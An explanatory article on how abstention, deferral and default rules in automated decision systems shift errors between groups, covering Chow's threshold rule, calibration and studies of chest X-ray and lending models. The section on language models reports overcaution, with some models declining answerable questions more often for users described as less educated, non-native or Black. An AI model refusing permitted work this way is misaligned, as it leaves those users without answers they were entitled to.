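# How fallback and deferral rules for low-data cases shape who bears AI errors

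## How automated systems pass on cases they cannot decide

Automated decision systems take data about a case, such as a loan application, a chest X-ray or a photograph of a face, and return an answer. When the data are thin or the answer is doubtful, many systems instead leave the case open, hand it to a person, or apply a fixed rule written in advance. The usual argument for this is accuracy. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, a survey by Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), points to medicine and engineering, where a wrong prediction can do serious harm, and adds that people then need to look at only a small number of cases. Those cases still have outcomes, which depend on choices that have little to do with the model.

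### The path of a case

A person who recently moved to a new country may apply for a loan with only a few months of credit records. The lender's system uses those records to predict, for example, that the applicant will repay, and attaches a confidence score, often the probability that the model assigns to its best answer. A *trigger* then tests the score, usually against a threshold. If the score clears the threshold, the model's decision stands. Otherwise, the model gives no prediction (*abstention*), and the case goes to the *fallback*, which is whatever happens to cases the model does not decide.

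The lender has three fallbacks. It can make no decision, so that the application sits in a queue until it lapses. It can send the file to a loan officer, which is an example of *deferral*, where a system abstains and a person or another system decides. Or it can apply a *default rule*, a fixed outcome or assumption for cases with missing or scarce data, such as refusing anyone with less than a year of records. In recommenders and other ranking systems, which *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (Doku, 2026) discusses, a typical default is instead to rank items by popularity, so a new user with no history sees what everyone else sees.

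Deferring cases does not require machine learning. A simple rule-based system may have no confidence score and instead defer a case because a field on a form is blank.

Researchers call this arrangement *selective prediction*, or *selective classification* when the output is a category, and they usually judge it by two numbers. *Coverage* is the share of cases the model decides itself, and *selective accuracy* is its accuracy on those cases. A stricter threshold usually raises selective accuracy but lowers coverage. In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) also compute both numbers within each group, and they found that letting a model abstain can raise average accuracy while lowering accuracy for the worst-off group. A *group* can be any set of people or cases compared with another, and *group coverage* is the share of one group's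 cases that the model decides. The groups in the paper combine a label with another attribute, such as patients who have fluid around the lung but no chest tube or other device.

A system's accuracy alone does not reliably predict how many cases it will pass on. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents on clinical audits, in which the agent reads a patient's record and answers a question about the care. Working alone, GPT-5.4 was right on 72.8% of cases and Sonnet 5 on 72.5%. For the agent and reviewers together to reach 76%, people had to review 39.2% of cases with GPT-5.4 but only 29.6% with Sonnet 5. A method called *learning to defer* trains a model and its deferral rule together, taking into account how well the human decides.

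### Two kinds of uncertainty

A low score can come from two different kinds of uncertainty, which Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019) illustrate with heads and tails in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*. *Aleatoric uncertainty* comes from randomness in the outcome itself, so more cases of the same kind would not remove it. Nobody can reliably predict a fair coin toss, however many tosses they have watched. *Epistemic uncertainty* comes from too little data or knowledge, and more of either could reduce it. Someone who speaks no Swahili also has a fifty-fifty chance of guessing whether "kichwa" means head or tail, but could look it up in a dictionary (it means head).

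The source of the uncertainty matters to the loan applicant because it bears on who could have prevented the problem. If people with exactly this history repay about half the time, more records of such people will not improve the prediction. If the lender has hardly ever lent to newcomers, the uncertainty comes from a gap in the lender's own data, but the applicant bears the consequences. Hüllermeier and Waegeman point out that the line between these two kinds of uncertainty can move, because a new kind of information may separate cases that used to look alike. For example, a record of rent payments might resolve uncertainty that had seemed to be due to chance.

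The score often does not show which kind of uncertainty is present, and it can miss epistemic uncertainty altogether. Hendrickx and colleagues distinguish *ambiguity rejection*, where the model cannot determine the right answer from the features it has, from *novelty rejection*, where the case is too unlike the training data. Many common classifiers learn only the border between categories, not how familiar a case is, so they can give a very unusual case a high score. Classifiers can also be confident and wrong on ordinary test images. Hüllermeier and Waegeman show two images that a classifier mislabelled, one as "typewriter keyboard" with 83% certainty and the other as "stone wall" with 88%.

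Catching unfamiliar cases takes a separate test of how far a case lies from the training data. Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift*, built one for a machine-learning model that uses weather and river flow to predict whether the Columbia River will be warmer than 18°C, a level that stresses salmon. When they moved the system to ten other river stations, the test marked every day at every station as unfamiliar and sent it to review. This was cautious, given that the model's error rates there ran from 33.6% to 82.8%, but it left reviewers to decide every case.

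Even on familiar cases, how well a trigger works depends on the score's *calibration*, the match between stated confidence and how often the prediction is right. About 80% of predictions with a score of 80% should be right. A score can be calibrated overall but not within a particular group. Suppose 1,000 people get a score of 80%, 900 from a large group and 100 from a small one. If the model is right about 738 of the 900 and 62 of the 100, it is right about 800 people in all, so the score is perfectly calibrated overall, even though predictions for the small group are right only 62% of the time. Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) assume this situation for demographic groups in *Unequal Uncertainty*, a study of British discrimination law.

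Some systems produce a *conformal prediction set* instead of a single score. This is a list of possible answers that contains the true one at a chosen rate, such as 90% of the time. A list that includes both "will repay" and "will default" is a natural reason to pass the case on. But the 90% is normally an average over all cases, so the rate can be lower for a particular kind of person.

### Chow's rule

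C. K. Chow gave the classic answer to where the threshold should sit. In 1957, according to *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (2019), Chow derived the best possible classifier for a fixed abstention penalty. Chow's later paper, *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), gave a general relation between the error rate and the rejection rate.

Let a mistake cost 1, a correct answer 0 and an abstention *c*. If the best answer has probability *p*, giving it costs 1 − *p* on average, while abstaining costs *c* for certain. So the model should abstain when 1 − *p* is greater than *c*, or in the usual form:

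*abstain when p < 1 − c*

When the probability is exactly 1 − *c*, answering and abstaining have the same expected loss. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues, 2020) uses the example of *c* = 0.2, which sets the threshold at 0.8. A system with that threshold answers whether the probability is 0.88 or 0.96. Both of the misread pictures above would have cleared the threshold. In a yes-or-no problem the better answer always has a probability of at least 0.5, so a *c* above 0.5 would rule out abstention.

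The penalty for rejecting a case, *c*, is hard to set in practice. In *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021) note that errors and rejections may be measured in different units, such as missed tumours and minutes of a radiologist's time. An organisation can avoid setting *c* by capping the error rate on the cases the model keeps and maximising coverage, the share of cases it keeps, or by fixing coverage and minimising error. But Franc and colleagues prove that both approaches lead to the same kind of rule as setting *c* does, a threshold on the expected error. A clinic that says its radiologists can read one scan in ten has in effect picked a value of *c*.

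The rule uses the same value of *c*, the harm of passing a case on, for everybody. Suppose a lender sets *c* at 0.1, on a scale where a wrong decision counts as 1, and two loan applicants each have a best-answer probability of 0.85. The rule passes both cases on, because the 15% risk of error is greater than 0.1. For an applicant with savings, the harm of a week's wait may be only 0.05, so passing the case on was the better choice. For an applicant whose rent is due, the harm may be 0.4, and it would have been better to accept the model's answer immediately.

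The cost of passing on a case does not have to be a single number. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) writes it as *c*(*x*), so that it can differ from case to case. Yu and colleagues keep the cost of a review fixed but vary the cost of a mistake. In their illustrative scenario, a missed hot day costs as much as 100 expert reviews and a false alarm as much as three. With a perfect reviewer, their system passes on a day that the model calls safe if the risk of error exceeds 1%, and a day that the model calls hot if the risk exceeds 33.3%. These costs are still measured in reviews, which are a cost to whoever runs the system. Including the cost of an applicant's wait would require finding out, for example, which applicants have rent due.

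### What being passed on costs a person

The most obvious burden is a wrong decision. Another is delay, which affects even people whose cases end well. Sargeant and colleagues describe how the two combine at a hypothetical lender that withholds uncertain predictions from its staff. Most applicants get a quick decision from a loan officer who has the model's help. Applicants with uncertain predictions wait longer, and whichever officer picks up the file decides without the model's help. Two people who are equally likely to repay can be handled differently because the model has less data about one person's group, even though the threshold for withholding predictions is formally the same for both.

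Default rules can also leave applicants to prove facts missing from the lender's records. If a rule treats income as zero until the applicant shows otherwise, the applicant has to find payslips. Applicants can also lose the service altogether when nobody ever decides their application, which has the same effect as a refusal but leaves them with no decision to appeal. The same person may wait a month, gather the documents and still get the wrong answer.

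### Adding up a group's errors

Wrong decisions are the easiest burden to count. For any group,

*total error = coverage × model error on kept cases + (1 − coverage) × fallback error*

where every term refers to that group alone. This is bookkeeping, true by definition, but it includes the term that coverage and selective accuracy leave out.

An invented example shows how much that term can matter. Two demographic groups, A and B, make up 90% and 10% of the people, though the arithmetic works for any groups. If the model decides every case, it errs on 5% of A and 15% of B. The operator then adds a trigger, so the model keeps only 95% of A's cases and 70% of B's, and its error on those cases falls to 3% for A and 10% for B. Kept cases therefore contribute 0.95 × 3% = 2.85 percentage points to A's total error and 0.70 × 10% = 7 points to B's. The rest of each group's error depends on how often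 the fallback errs on the remaining 5% of A's cases and 30% of B's.

| What happens to passed-on cases | Total error, group A | Total error, group B | Total error, everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| No trigger: the model decides every case | 5% | 15% | 6% |
| Reviewers decide and err on 20% | 2.85 + 1.00 = 3.85% | 7 + 6 = 13% | 4.77% |
| Reviewers decide and err on 5% | 2.85 + 0.25 = 3.1% | 7 + 1.5 = 8.5% | 3.64% |
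| Automatic refusal, wrong for 60% | 2.85 + 3.00 = 5.85% | 7 + 18 = 25% | 7.77% |

The last three rows use the same model and trigger and differ only in the fallback. Changing it raises B's error rate from 8.5% to 25%, and A's from 3.1% to 5.85%. B's rate rises more because B makes up 10% of the people but 40% of the passed-on cases. The fallback also affects which kind of mistake is made. Reviewers sometimes approve a bad loan, and the lender takes the loss. When the fallback is automatic refusal, the only possible mistake is refusing someone who should have had the loan.

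Both sets of reviewers in the table improve on the model, but Yu and colleagues prove that review raises overall accuracy only if the reviewer is more accurate than the model on the cases passed on. In their river test, the model alone was right 92.7% of the time. Simulated reviewers with 90% accuracy lowered the combined accuracy to 91.3%, and those with 95% accuracy raised it to 93.6%. Reviewers needed about 93% accuracy to match the model alone. This threshold is high because the rule selects days for review based on the harm a miss could do, so it includes many days that the model had right.

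Passing on cases reduces a group's errors only if reviewers are wrong less often than the model would have been on those cases, and that threshold differs between groups. In the invented example, the model would have been wrong on 43% of A's passed-on cases but only about 27% of B's. If reviewers are wrong on 35% of each group's passed-on cases, group A's total error falls from 5% to 4.6%, while group B's rises from 15% to 17.5%. The overall error rate still falls slightly, from 6% to 5.89%, so an operator who tracks only that figure will see an improvement.

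## Which cases are flagged as uncertain

The invented lending example assumed that group B made up 10% of the people and 40% of the passed-on cases. In a real system, a group's share of those cases depends on how the system computes confidence and on how many similar cases the model learned from. Scarce data can make the confidence score too low or too high. *Over-flagging* means the trigger sends a group's cases to the fallback more often than the risk of error warrants. *Under-flagging* means the model keeps a group's cases even though it often gets them wrong.

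### How a system computes confidence

Most classifiers produce one raw number for each possible answer, called a *logit*, and convert the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. The simplest confidence score is the highest of these probabilities. Another is based on *entropy*, which measures how spread out the probabilities are:

*H = −Σ pₖ log pₖ*

Here *pₖ* is the probability of answer *k*, and higher entropy means lower confidence. Both scores rank cases in the same order when there are two possible answers, but they can differ when there are three or more. Suppose a model gives one scan probabilities of 60%, 40% and 0% for three diagnoses, and another scan 60%, 20% and 20%. The highest probability is the same, but the entropy is 0.97 bits for the first scan and 1.37 bits for the second, so an entropy threshold of 1.2 bits would flag only the second.

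Disagreement between models is also a sign of uncertainty. Monte Carlo dropout measures it without training several models, by running one model many times with random parts of the network switched off. Mitton, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing When to Defer*, ran models 100 times per prediction to forecast whether students would answer maths questions correctly. Suppose every run gives one student a 50% chance of answering correctly, while for another student half the runs give 10% and half give 90%. The average is 50% for both, so the entropy of the average is 1 bit. Subtracting the average entropy of the single runs leaves 0 for the first student and 0.53 bits for the second, and the second result suggests epistemic uncertainty. Mitton and colleagues caution that this subtraction does not always cleanly separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty.

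The choice of confidence score can change which groups' cases are deferred, even when the model's answers stay the same. Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta (2026), in *The Margin Knows the Background*, tested this on three vision-language models, which classify images by matching them to text descriptions. One dataset shows waterbirds and landbirds against water or land, so the groups are combinations of bird and background, not people. The thresholds were set for 80% coverage, the share of images the model decides itself. When the score was the *margin*, the difference between the two highest logits, coverage of the worst-covered group was 13.3 to 22.0 percentage points below the overall figure. With the highest logit alone, it was 4.0 to 6.2 points below. In the case with the widest gap, the model decided about 60% of the worst-covered group's images with the margin and about 76% with the highest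 logit.

The margin seems to be wide when the bird and its background suggest the same answer. When the researchers pasted the same birds onto new scenes, switching between land and water changed the margin 1.4 to 1.7 times as much as switching to another scene of the same type. A waterbird in a forest therefore tends to get a smaller margin.

With the more even score, the error rate among the images the models kept rose by 1.5 to 2.3 points. On a second dataset, of everyday objects in six settings, the highest logit narrowed the coverage gap by at most 4.3 points and raised the error rate in the worst setting by 5.4 to 6.6 points. For one model, mixing random noise into the margin did at least as well on both the gap and overall errors. A small coverage gap is not evidence of a good trigger, because enough noise always evens out coverage, since a random score is unrelated to group membership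 or anything else.

### Why scarce data can push the score either way

Suppose a lender has records of three past borrowers with a new applicant's exact profile, and none of them defaulted. A method that uses the observed repayment rate as its estimate predicts repayment with 100% confidence, just as it would after a hundred such borrowers. No confidence threshold would flag the applicant's case as uncertain, even though the prediction is based on only three records.

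O'Neill and Costello (2026), in *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning*, contrast this with an old Bayesian formula, the rule of succession. If *K* of *N* past cases had the outcome, the formula estimates its probability as

*(K + 1) / (N + 2)*

The estimated risk of default is 1/5, or 20%, after three borrowers with no defaults, and 1/102, or about 1%, after a hundred with none. A lender that requires a 90% estimated chance of repayment would flag a newcomer in the first case but not in the second. If people with this profile nearly always repay, the lender will flag too many of them until it has records of eight such borrowers with no defaults.

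Many machine-learning models instead merge small groups into larger ones to avoid treating noise as a pattern, a practice called regularisation. The newcomer might then get the score of all young renters, say 97%. That score may be well supported for young renters in general but quite wrong for newcomers, and it would not trigger a review of the newcomer's case.

People with rare profiles are often members of demographic minorities. In Adult, a standard dataset for predicting incomes, O'Neill and Costello found that 37% of non-white people shared their exact recorded profile with a group of 25 or fewer, compared with 9% of white people. Any rule a system applies to such small groups therefore affects a larger share of non-white people in that dataset.

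### Calibration within a group

Checking calibration over all cases will not reliably catch these problems. In the earlier example of 1,000 people with a score of 80%, the model was right about only 62 of the 100 people in the small group. A threshold of 75% would flag no one, so the small group's 38 wrong predictions would go through. If the scores matched each group's true accuracy, 82% and 62%, the same threshold would flag the entire small group. Scores can also be too low. If the model were right about 95% of the small group but still gave them a score of 80%, a threshold of 90% would flag all of them unnecessarily.

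The usual measure of calibration, *expected calibration error*, groups predictions by confidence and averages the absolute gap between accuracy and average confidence in each group, weighted by group size. Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, computed it for 23 small and medium-sized language models, using the same 1,000 multiple-choice questions in seven languages. Calibration was significantly better in English than in any other language except French. Language still mattered after the researchers controlled for accuracy, so harder questions alone do not explain the difference. A threshold tuned on English could therefore flag too many or too few cases in Hindi or Japanese, but expected calibration error does not show which, because it ignores whether confidence is above or below accuracy.

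One remedy is *multicalibration*, which requires scores to be calibrated in many subgroups at once. O'Neill and Costello point out that the number of subgroups grows exponentially with the number of attributes, and that corrections for small subgroups are based on only a few records. They tested one such method on a bank's marketing data. Of 737 customers with one profile, 5 opened a term deposit, but the corrected model predicted that all 737 would. They say the method probably overcompensated for predictions that were too low in overlapping groups.

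### Rare classes in chest X-rays

Some of the clearest evidence that scarcity affects flagging concerns *label classes* (the categories a model is trying to tell apart) rather than demographic groups. In *Too Much of the Same*, Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) tested three machine-learning methods for deferring cases to a person. Selective prediction uses the highest probability the model assigns to any class. Compare Confidence compares the model's confidence with a prediction of human error. Realizable Surrogate trains the classifier and the deferral score together.

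The researchers first used these methods to detect pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, in chest X-rays. Images with the condition made up 3.21% of the training data. With coverage set at 90%, a method that picked cases at random would defer about 10% of every class. Realizable Surrogate deferred 38.1% of the pneumothorax cases, selective prediction 48.3% and Compare Confidence 46%.

At these rates, patients with a collapsed lung were four to five times as likely as the average patient to have their scan read by a human, which makes that reader's skill at spotting the condition unusually important. Collapsed lungs still made up only about 12% to 16% of deferred scans, if the condition was as rare in the test images as in training. The rates do not prove that the model flagged too many of these scans, since it may well have been wrong about many of them.

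A rare condition may also be hard to see, so the X-rays alone cannot show that scarcity was the cause. To test this, Pesenti and colleagues took three other datasets, made one class rarer in the training data and retrained the models, again with coverage at 90%. The table shows the share of deferred cases from that class before and after the change.

| Task | Realizable Surrogate | Selective prediction | Compare Confidence |
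|---|---|---|---|
| Galaxies: smooth or not | 51.3% → 89.7% | 53.2% → 91.2% | 45.9% → 67.4% |
| Tweets: hate speech, offensive or neither | 47.2% → 92.5% | 47.4% → 91.9% | 50.2% → 89.8% |
| Photographs in ten categories | 5.6% → 29.9% | 6.8% → 27.3% | 6.5% → 33.0% |

The share rose in all nine comparisons, which is good evidence that removing examples of a class is enough to make a model defer more cases from that class. The resulting imbalance among deferred cases may itself cause errors, since Pesenti and colleagues also found that people judge unbalanced sets of cases less accurately.

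These findings are about diagnostic classes such as pneumothorax, not race, sex or age. Nobody knows which patients belong to the pneumothorax class until someone has read the scan, whereas a hospital may have a patient's age on file from the start. A demographic group that is rare in the training data might get the same treatment, but only if the model's confidence drops for its members, and regularisation can prevent that drop.

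### Abstaining on large groups with mixed outcomes

O'Neill and Costello argue that a confidence threshold abstains most often on the smallest subgroups, which tend to be minorities. Their own Bayesian classifier abstains on a different set of people. It groups people whose recorded features are identical and gives them all the same prediction, because nothing in the data distinguishes them. It then estimates how many people in a new group of the same size could plausibly have the outcome. It predicts no for the group if "none of them" is plausible and "all of them" is not, and yes in the reverse case.

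When "will reoffend" and "won't reoffend" are both plausible predictions for a group, the group is usually small. If 3 of 6 people reoffended, there is too little data to rule out either prediction, so the method picks one that keeps the totals for broader groups plausible. If 51 of 100 reoffended, the method abstains, because there is enough data to rule out both predictions, each of which would be wrong for about half the group.

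The groups without a prediction are therefore much larger than average. The group sizes below follow from O'Neill and Costello's counts.

| Dataset and outcome | People | Share without a prediction | Average group without a prediction | Average group overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, reoffending | 5,388 | 9.6% | 74 | 4 |
| Bank Marketing, opening a deposit | 45,211 | 11.3% | 160 | 10 |
| Adult, income level | 45,222 | 50.4% | 362 | 33 |

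One of the COMPAS groups consists of 126 non-white men aged 25 to 45 who were charged with misdemeanour battery and had one to five prior offences. Within two years 45% reoffended, but all three conventional models in the comparison predicted that none would. O'Neill and Costello note that wrongly predicting reoffending harms defendants, while failing to predict it harms victims.

Some of the abstention comes from how the researchers recorded the data. Their version of the Adult dataset reduces education to "high" or "low" and age to three bands, so very different people can have identical records.

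The method avoids over-flagging small groups, but its answer for a person with a rare profile depends partly on other people's records. It is unclear how accurate those answers are. On the COMPAS cases where it made a prediction, the method was right 77.6% of the time, compared with 67.4% to 68.7% for the conventional models. But it had access to every record it was scored on, while the other models had trained on 80% of them, and O'Neill and Costello left a test on unseen data for later work.

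### A system that flagged evenly by gender

Models can flag different groups at similar rates. Mitton and colleagues had their student models abstain on the 20% of predictions with the most disagreement between runs. In all three models, the abstention rate was between 19% and 22% for female students, male students and those of unspecified gender. The trigger was also useful, because the predictions it flagged were wrong 1.45 to 1.60 times as often as the others.

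The same trigger flagged predictions less evenly by age. It flagged 15% to 18% of predictions for students in school Years 5 to 8 and 22% to 29% for those in Years 9 to 11. Mitton and colleagues think this is because older students get harder questions. That explanation is plausible, and the gap shows why auditing one attribute can't establish that flagging is even across another. The dataset also includes only students with at least 100 recorded answers, so the test excludes those who rarely use the platform, the most obvious low-data group.

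### Language models that decline, hedge or guess

A chatbot often has no reviewer behind it, so when it declines a question, the user gets no answer. It also usually has no explicit threshold for declining, so how often it declines depends on its training and the prompt, and varies widely between models. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) gave eight models multiple-choice questions about Arctic science and let them abstain. When a correct option was present, ChatGPT 5.6 Terra never abstained, the Gemini models did so about 6% of the time, the Claude models 36.1% to 48.5% and ChatGPT Astra 63.0%. When a wrong option replaced the correct one, abstention rose by only 1.5 to 11.1 percentage points, far less than it should have, since no option was then right. On this test, whether a user got an answer depended much more on the model than on whether a correct option was available.

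Guessing is the more common failure where training data are thin. *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private* (Aijaz, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) tested five open models on 791,060 obscure facts in Arabic and English. Each model failed to show knowledge of 67% to 93% of the facts in each language. Longer reasoning hardly helped, since at least 98.8% of the reasoning text models produced on unknown facts led to a wrong answer. For any two model families, 75% to 91% of the facts unknown to at least one were unknown to both, so deferring an obscure question from one language model to another is unlikely to help much.

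Speakers of less common languages seem to receive unflagged uncertain answers more often than refusals. According to *Lost in the Tower of Babel* (2026), models that should arguably abstain in these languages instead reply in the wrong language, translate badly or write code that does not work. Outright refusals are rare. *HealMed* (2026) tested four models on medical questions in nine languages, with 400 answers per language. GPT-4o refused 0.44% of the time overall, but 1.50% in Swahili and 2.00% in Zulu, which together accounted for 14 of its 16 refusals. The newer GPT-5.4 refused 0.06% of the time overall and Gemini-3-Flash never refused, but these low rates benefit users only if the answers are correct.

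The prompt can reverse the pattern. *More Capable, Less Faithful* (2026) tested models on solvable and unsolvable maths problems in English, French and Greek. With a standard prompt, two Qwen3 models did better in Greek than in English, catching more unsolvable problems and wrongly declining fewer solvable ones. A second prompt made every model abstain far more often. With it, the models built to be multilingual caught unsolvable problems at similar rates in all three languages, but they wrongly declined more solvable ones in French and Greek than in English, so French and Greek speakers would miss more answers they could have had.

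A hedge such as "probably" leaves the user to decide how far to trust an answer, and users read hedges differently. Terranova and colleagues asked native speakers how confident a model seemed from its wording. Japanese speakers rated expressions of high certainty lower than speakers of the other six languages did, while Italian and Hindi speakers rated the least certain expressions higher. Each language had only seven to ten raters, so the size of these differences is uncertain.

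Models may also decline because of who the user appears to be, which has little to do with uncertainty about the answer. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) placed short user biographies before multiple-choice questions. Claude Opus declined almost 11% of questions when the biography described a less educated, non-native English speaker, against 3.61% when there was no biography. It answered some of the declined questions correctly for other users. GPT-4 and Llama 3 showed no such increase.

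In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) compared users stating their identity with users signalling it through dialect. They asked two models to complete sentences about gender, race, religion and politics. Qwen 3 never declined. Gemma 3 12B was 7.5 percentage points more likely to decline when the user claimed to be a Black man than when he claimed to be a white man. Most of these refusals were evasions, such as asking for the full prompt.

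Gemma refused far less often when the request instead used African American Vernacular English and did not mention race, which Haq and Saldías call a "dialect jailbreak". The drop seems to come more from leaving out the user's self-description than from using the dialect. In their counts, Gemma evaded 630 requests when the user identified as Black, 116 when the request was in the dialect, and 95 when it was in standard English with no self-description.

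Other studies vary the persona the model plays rather than the user it talks to. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) found more false refusals for personas such as Black, Muslim or transgender people in some tasks and model families. In *Behavioral Coherence* (2025), models answered a survey on abortion stigma as 627 invented people. Llama 3.1 8B refused at least once in three runs for 61.2% of the personas without a high school education, compared with 4.2% of those with some college. No other model refused. A researcher using Llama to simulate public opinion would have had gaps in the answers of most of the least educated respondents.

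## Accuracy on the cases the model keeps

Usually nobody checks the answers that a model keeps. Jones and colleagues found that abstention can make these answers more accurate on average but less accurate for the group that had the lowest accuracy to begin with. Much of the later work on this question builds on their study.

### A chest X-ray example

Jones and colleagues trained one of their models to detect pleural effusion, which is fluid around the lung, in chest X-rays. Doctors often drain the fluid with a chest tube, so many patients with fluid have a tube in the X-ray and most patients without fluid do not. A model can therefore do well by detecting the tube, but it will then tend to miss patients who have fluid without a tube or other support device. These patients most need a diagnosis, because doctors may not have found or treated their fluid yet.

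A post on the Stanford AI Lab blog explains why one might expect abstention to help the worst-off group. Abstention raises average accuracy, so it must remove wrong answers at a higher rate than right ones. Wrong answers come disproportionately from the worst-off group, so that group's accuracy should rise fastest.

The argument fails if the model is confident when it is wrong. When a patient has fluid but no tube, a model that relies on the tube confidently predicts "no fluid". The score clears the threshold, so the scan never reaches a radiologist. As the threshold became stricter, accuracy for these patients sometimes rose and sometimes fell. It never rose by more than 10 percentage points until the model was answering so few cases that the estimates were noisy.

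The effect may be weaker in an ordinary hospital, because the researchers selected the training images so that fluid and a support device were either both present or both absent in 90% of them.

### Signed margins

To explain the result, Jones and colleagues combine confidence and correctness in one number. For a yes-or-no question, they define confidence as

*c = ½ log(p / (1 − p))*

where *p* is the probability the model gives its answer. This is 0 when *p* is 50% and 1 when *p* is about 88%. Their *margin* is this confidence, with a minus sign if the answer is wrong. "Signed margin" is a clearer name here, since "margin" above meant the gap between the two highest logits. An answer given with 88% probability has a signed margin of +1 if it is right and −1 if it is wrong.

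With a threshold of *t*, the system keeps right answers with a signed margin of at least *t* and wrong answers with a signed margin of −*t* or lower. It abstains on everything in between. If *F*(*x*) is the share of cases with a signed margin below *x*, the accuracy on kept cases is

*A(t) = (1 − F(t)) / (F(−t) + 1 − F(t))*

The numerator is the share of cases that the model keeps and gets right. The denominator is the share it keeps.

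In an invented population of 1,000 people, 900 belong to a large group and 100 to a small one. The signed margins in each group follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The mean is 1.5 in the large group and −0.25 in the small group.

| | Accuracy with no threshold | Accuracy at *t* = 1 | Share kept at *t* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large group | 93% | 99% | 70% |
| Small group | 40% | 32% | 33% |
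| Everyone | 88% | 96% | 66% |

In the small group, wrong answers tend to be more confident than right ones, so the threshold removes 74% of the right answers and only 62% of the wrong ones. An operator who looks only at the bottom row will miss this and see a clear success. The group's uncorrected mistakes fell from 60 to 23, but its share of the system's mistakes rose from 60 of 120 to 23 of 28. Its total error now depends on what the fallback does with the other 67 people.

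### When a stricter threshold lowers accuracy

Jones and colleagues prove a general version of this result in their Proposition 1. It applies when the distribution of signed margins is symmetric and *left-log-concave*, meaning that the logarithm of *F* curves downward everywhere up to the mean. Roughly, mistakes have to become rare quickly enough as confidence rises. Normal distributions and some distributions with two peaks meet both conditions.

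Under these conditions, if the model is right at least half the time when it answers every case, a stricter threshold never lowers accuracy on the cases it keeps; otherwise, a stricter threshold never raises it. A second proposition extends this to some distributions that are skewed towards right answers in the first case and towards wrong answers in the second.

Abstention has a good reputation partly because it raises average accuracy for most models that anyone would consider using, which are right more than half the time overall. Accuracy for a small group can be below 50% without affecting the average much.

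### Abstaining without regard to group

A group can also fall behind while its accuracy rises. To measure this, Jones and colleagues compare each system with a *group-agnostic reference*, an imaginary system that keeps as many right answers and as many wrong answers as the real one, but picks them at random from all the model's right answers and all its wrong ones. In the invented population, the real system keeps 72% of right answers and 24% of wrong ones. The reference keeps those same percentages within each group. The small group's accuracy is 67% under the reference and 32% under the real system, while the large group's is 98% under the reference and 99% under the real system.

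Nobody could build the reference, because that would require knowing in advance which answers are right. It is still a modest standard, since it does not favour the worse-off group.

Suppose the small group's mean signed margin were 0.5, so that the model classified 69% of the group correctly with no threshold. At *t* = 1, its accuracy would rise to 82%, but the reference would reach 92%.

The reference is hard to beat when the initial gap is large. As the threshold rises from zero, the first cases to go are those on which the model is almost undecided, and about half of those answers are wrong. A group with many mistakes needs to have many such cases if it is to shed its mistakes as fast as the reference does. Jones and colleagues prove that when both groups start above 50% accuracy, the worse-off group can match the reference at every threshold only if

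*its density of undecided cases ÷ the others' density ≥ its error rate ÷ the others' error rate*

In the last example, the small group's error rate is 4.6 times the large group's (31% against 7%), but relative to its size it has only 2.7 times as many nearly undecided cases. The wider the initial gap in error rates, the more undecided cases the group needs. In simulations with mixtures of normal distributions, groups rarely met the condition.

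They also prove that if the two groups' signed margins follow the same bell-shaped curve, with one shifted lower, the lower group does no better than the reference at any threshold. The chest X-ray data roughly fit this pattern, and the patients with fluid but no device did much worse than the reference at every threshold.

### Results on five datasets

Jones and colleagues tested five datasets on which models were already known to rely on misleading cues. None of the groups is defined purely by demographics, although one of the cues is gender.

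| Dataset | Task | Group with the lowest accuracy | Its accuracy as coverage falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Say whether a person is blond | Blond men | Falls |
| Waterbirds | Tell waterbirds from landbirds | Waterbirds against land | Mixed |
| CheXpert-device | Detect fluid around the lung | Patients with fluid but no support device | Mixed |
| CivilComments | Detect toxic comments | Toxic comments that mention Christianity | Mixed |
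| MultiNLI | Say whether one sentence implies, contradicts or is neutral towards another | Neutral pairs with a negation word | Rises slowly |

Average accuracy rose on all five datasets. CelebA fits Proposition 1 well, since the model was right about fewer than half of the blond men before it abstained on any cases. Neither proposition covers Waterbirds or CheXpert-device, where the worst-off groups started above 50% accuracy but had signed margins skewed towards confident mistakes. Accuracy for those groups rose and then fell.

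On MultiNLI, accuracy rose in every group at first, but unequally. When the model answered half of all cases, accuracy had risen from 65% to 75% in the worst-off group and from 77% to 95% in the next worst. The gap between these two groups grew from 12 points to 20, and the ratio of their error rates grew from 1.5 to 5.

Scarcity partly explains which group fared worst. On the first four datasets, the worst-off group was also the smallest, with between 0.9% and 4.9% of the training examples. On MultiNLI, the smallest group was pairs in which one sentence implies the other and a negation word appears, but a different group fared worst.

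The patterns were similar when the researchers measured confidence with Monte Carlo dropout, which did slightly worse. But they chose datasets known to contain misleading cues, so the results show that abstention can hurt a group, but not how often it does.

### Tests on newer models

In their 2026 experiments on vision-language models, Sahoo and colleagues included a partial replication. They used the same images and models throughout but described the two classes in the Waterbirds data either with the plain words "waterbird" and "landbird" or with the names of 200 species. The table shows how error rates on kept images changed when the target coverage fell from 90% to 70%, with the gap between the two highest logits as the confidence score.

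| Model | Plain words: worst group | Plain words: overall | Species names: worst group | Species names: overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI CLIP | 57.2% → 60.8% | 27.9% → 24.6% | 30.6% → 24.0% | 12.6% → 6.9% |
| LAION CLIP | 73.0% → 78.6% | 37.2% → 34.7% | 30.0% → 21.4% | 10.0% → 5.0% |
| SigLIP | 51.2% → 52.7% | 14.6% → 10.3% | 6.7% → 3.5% | 2.8% → 0.7% |

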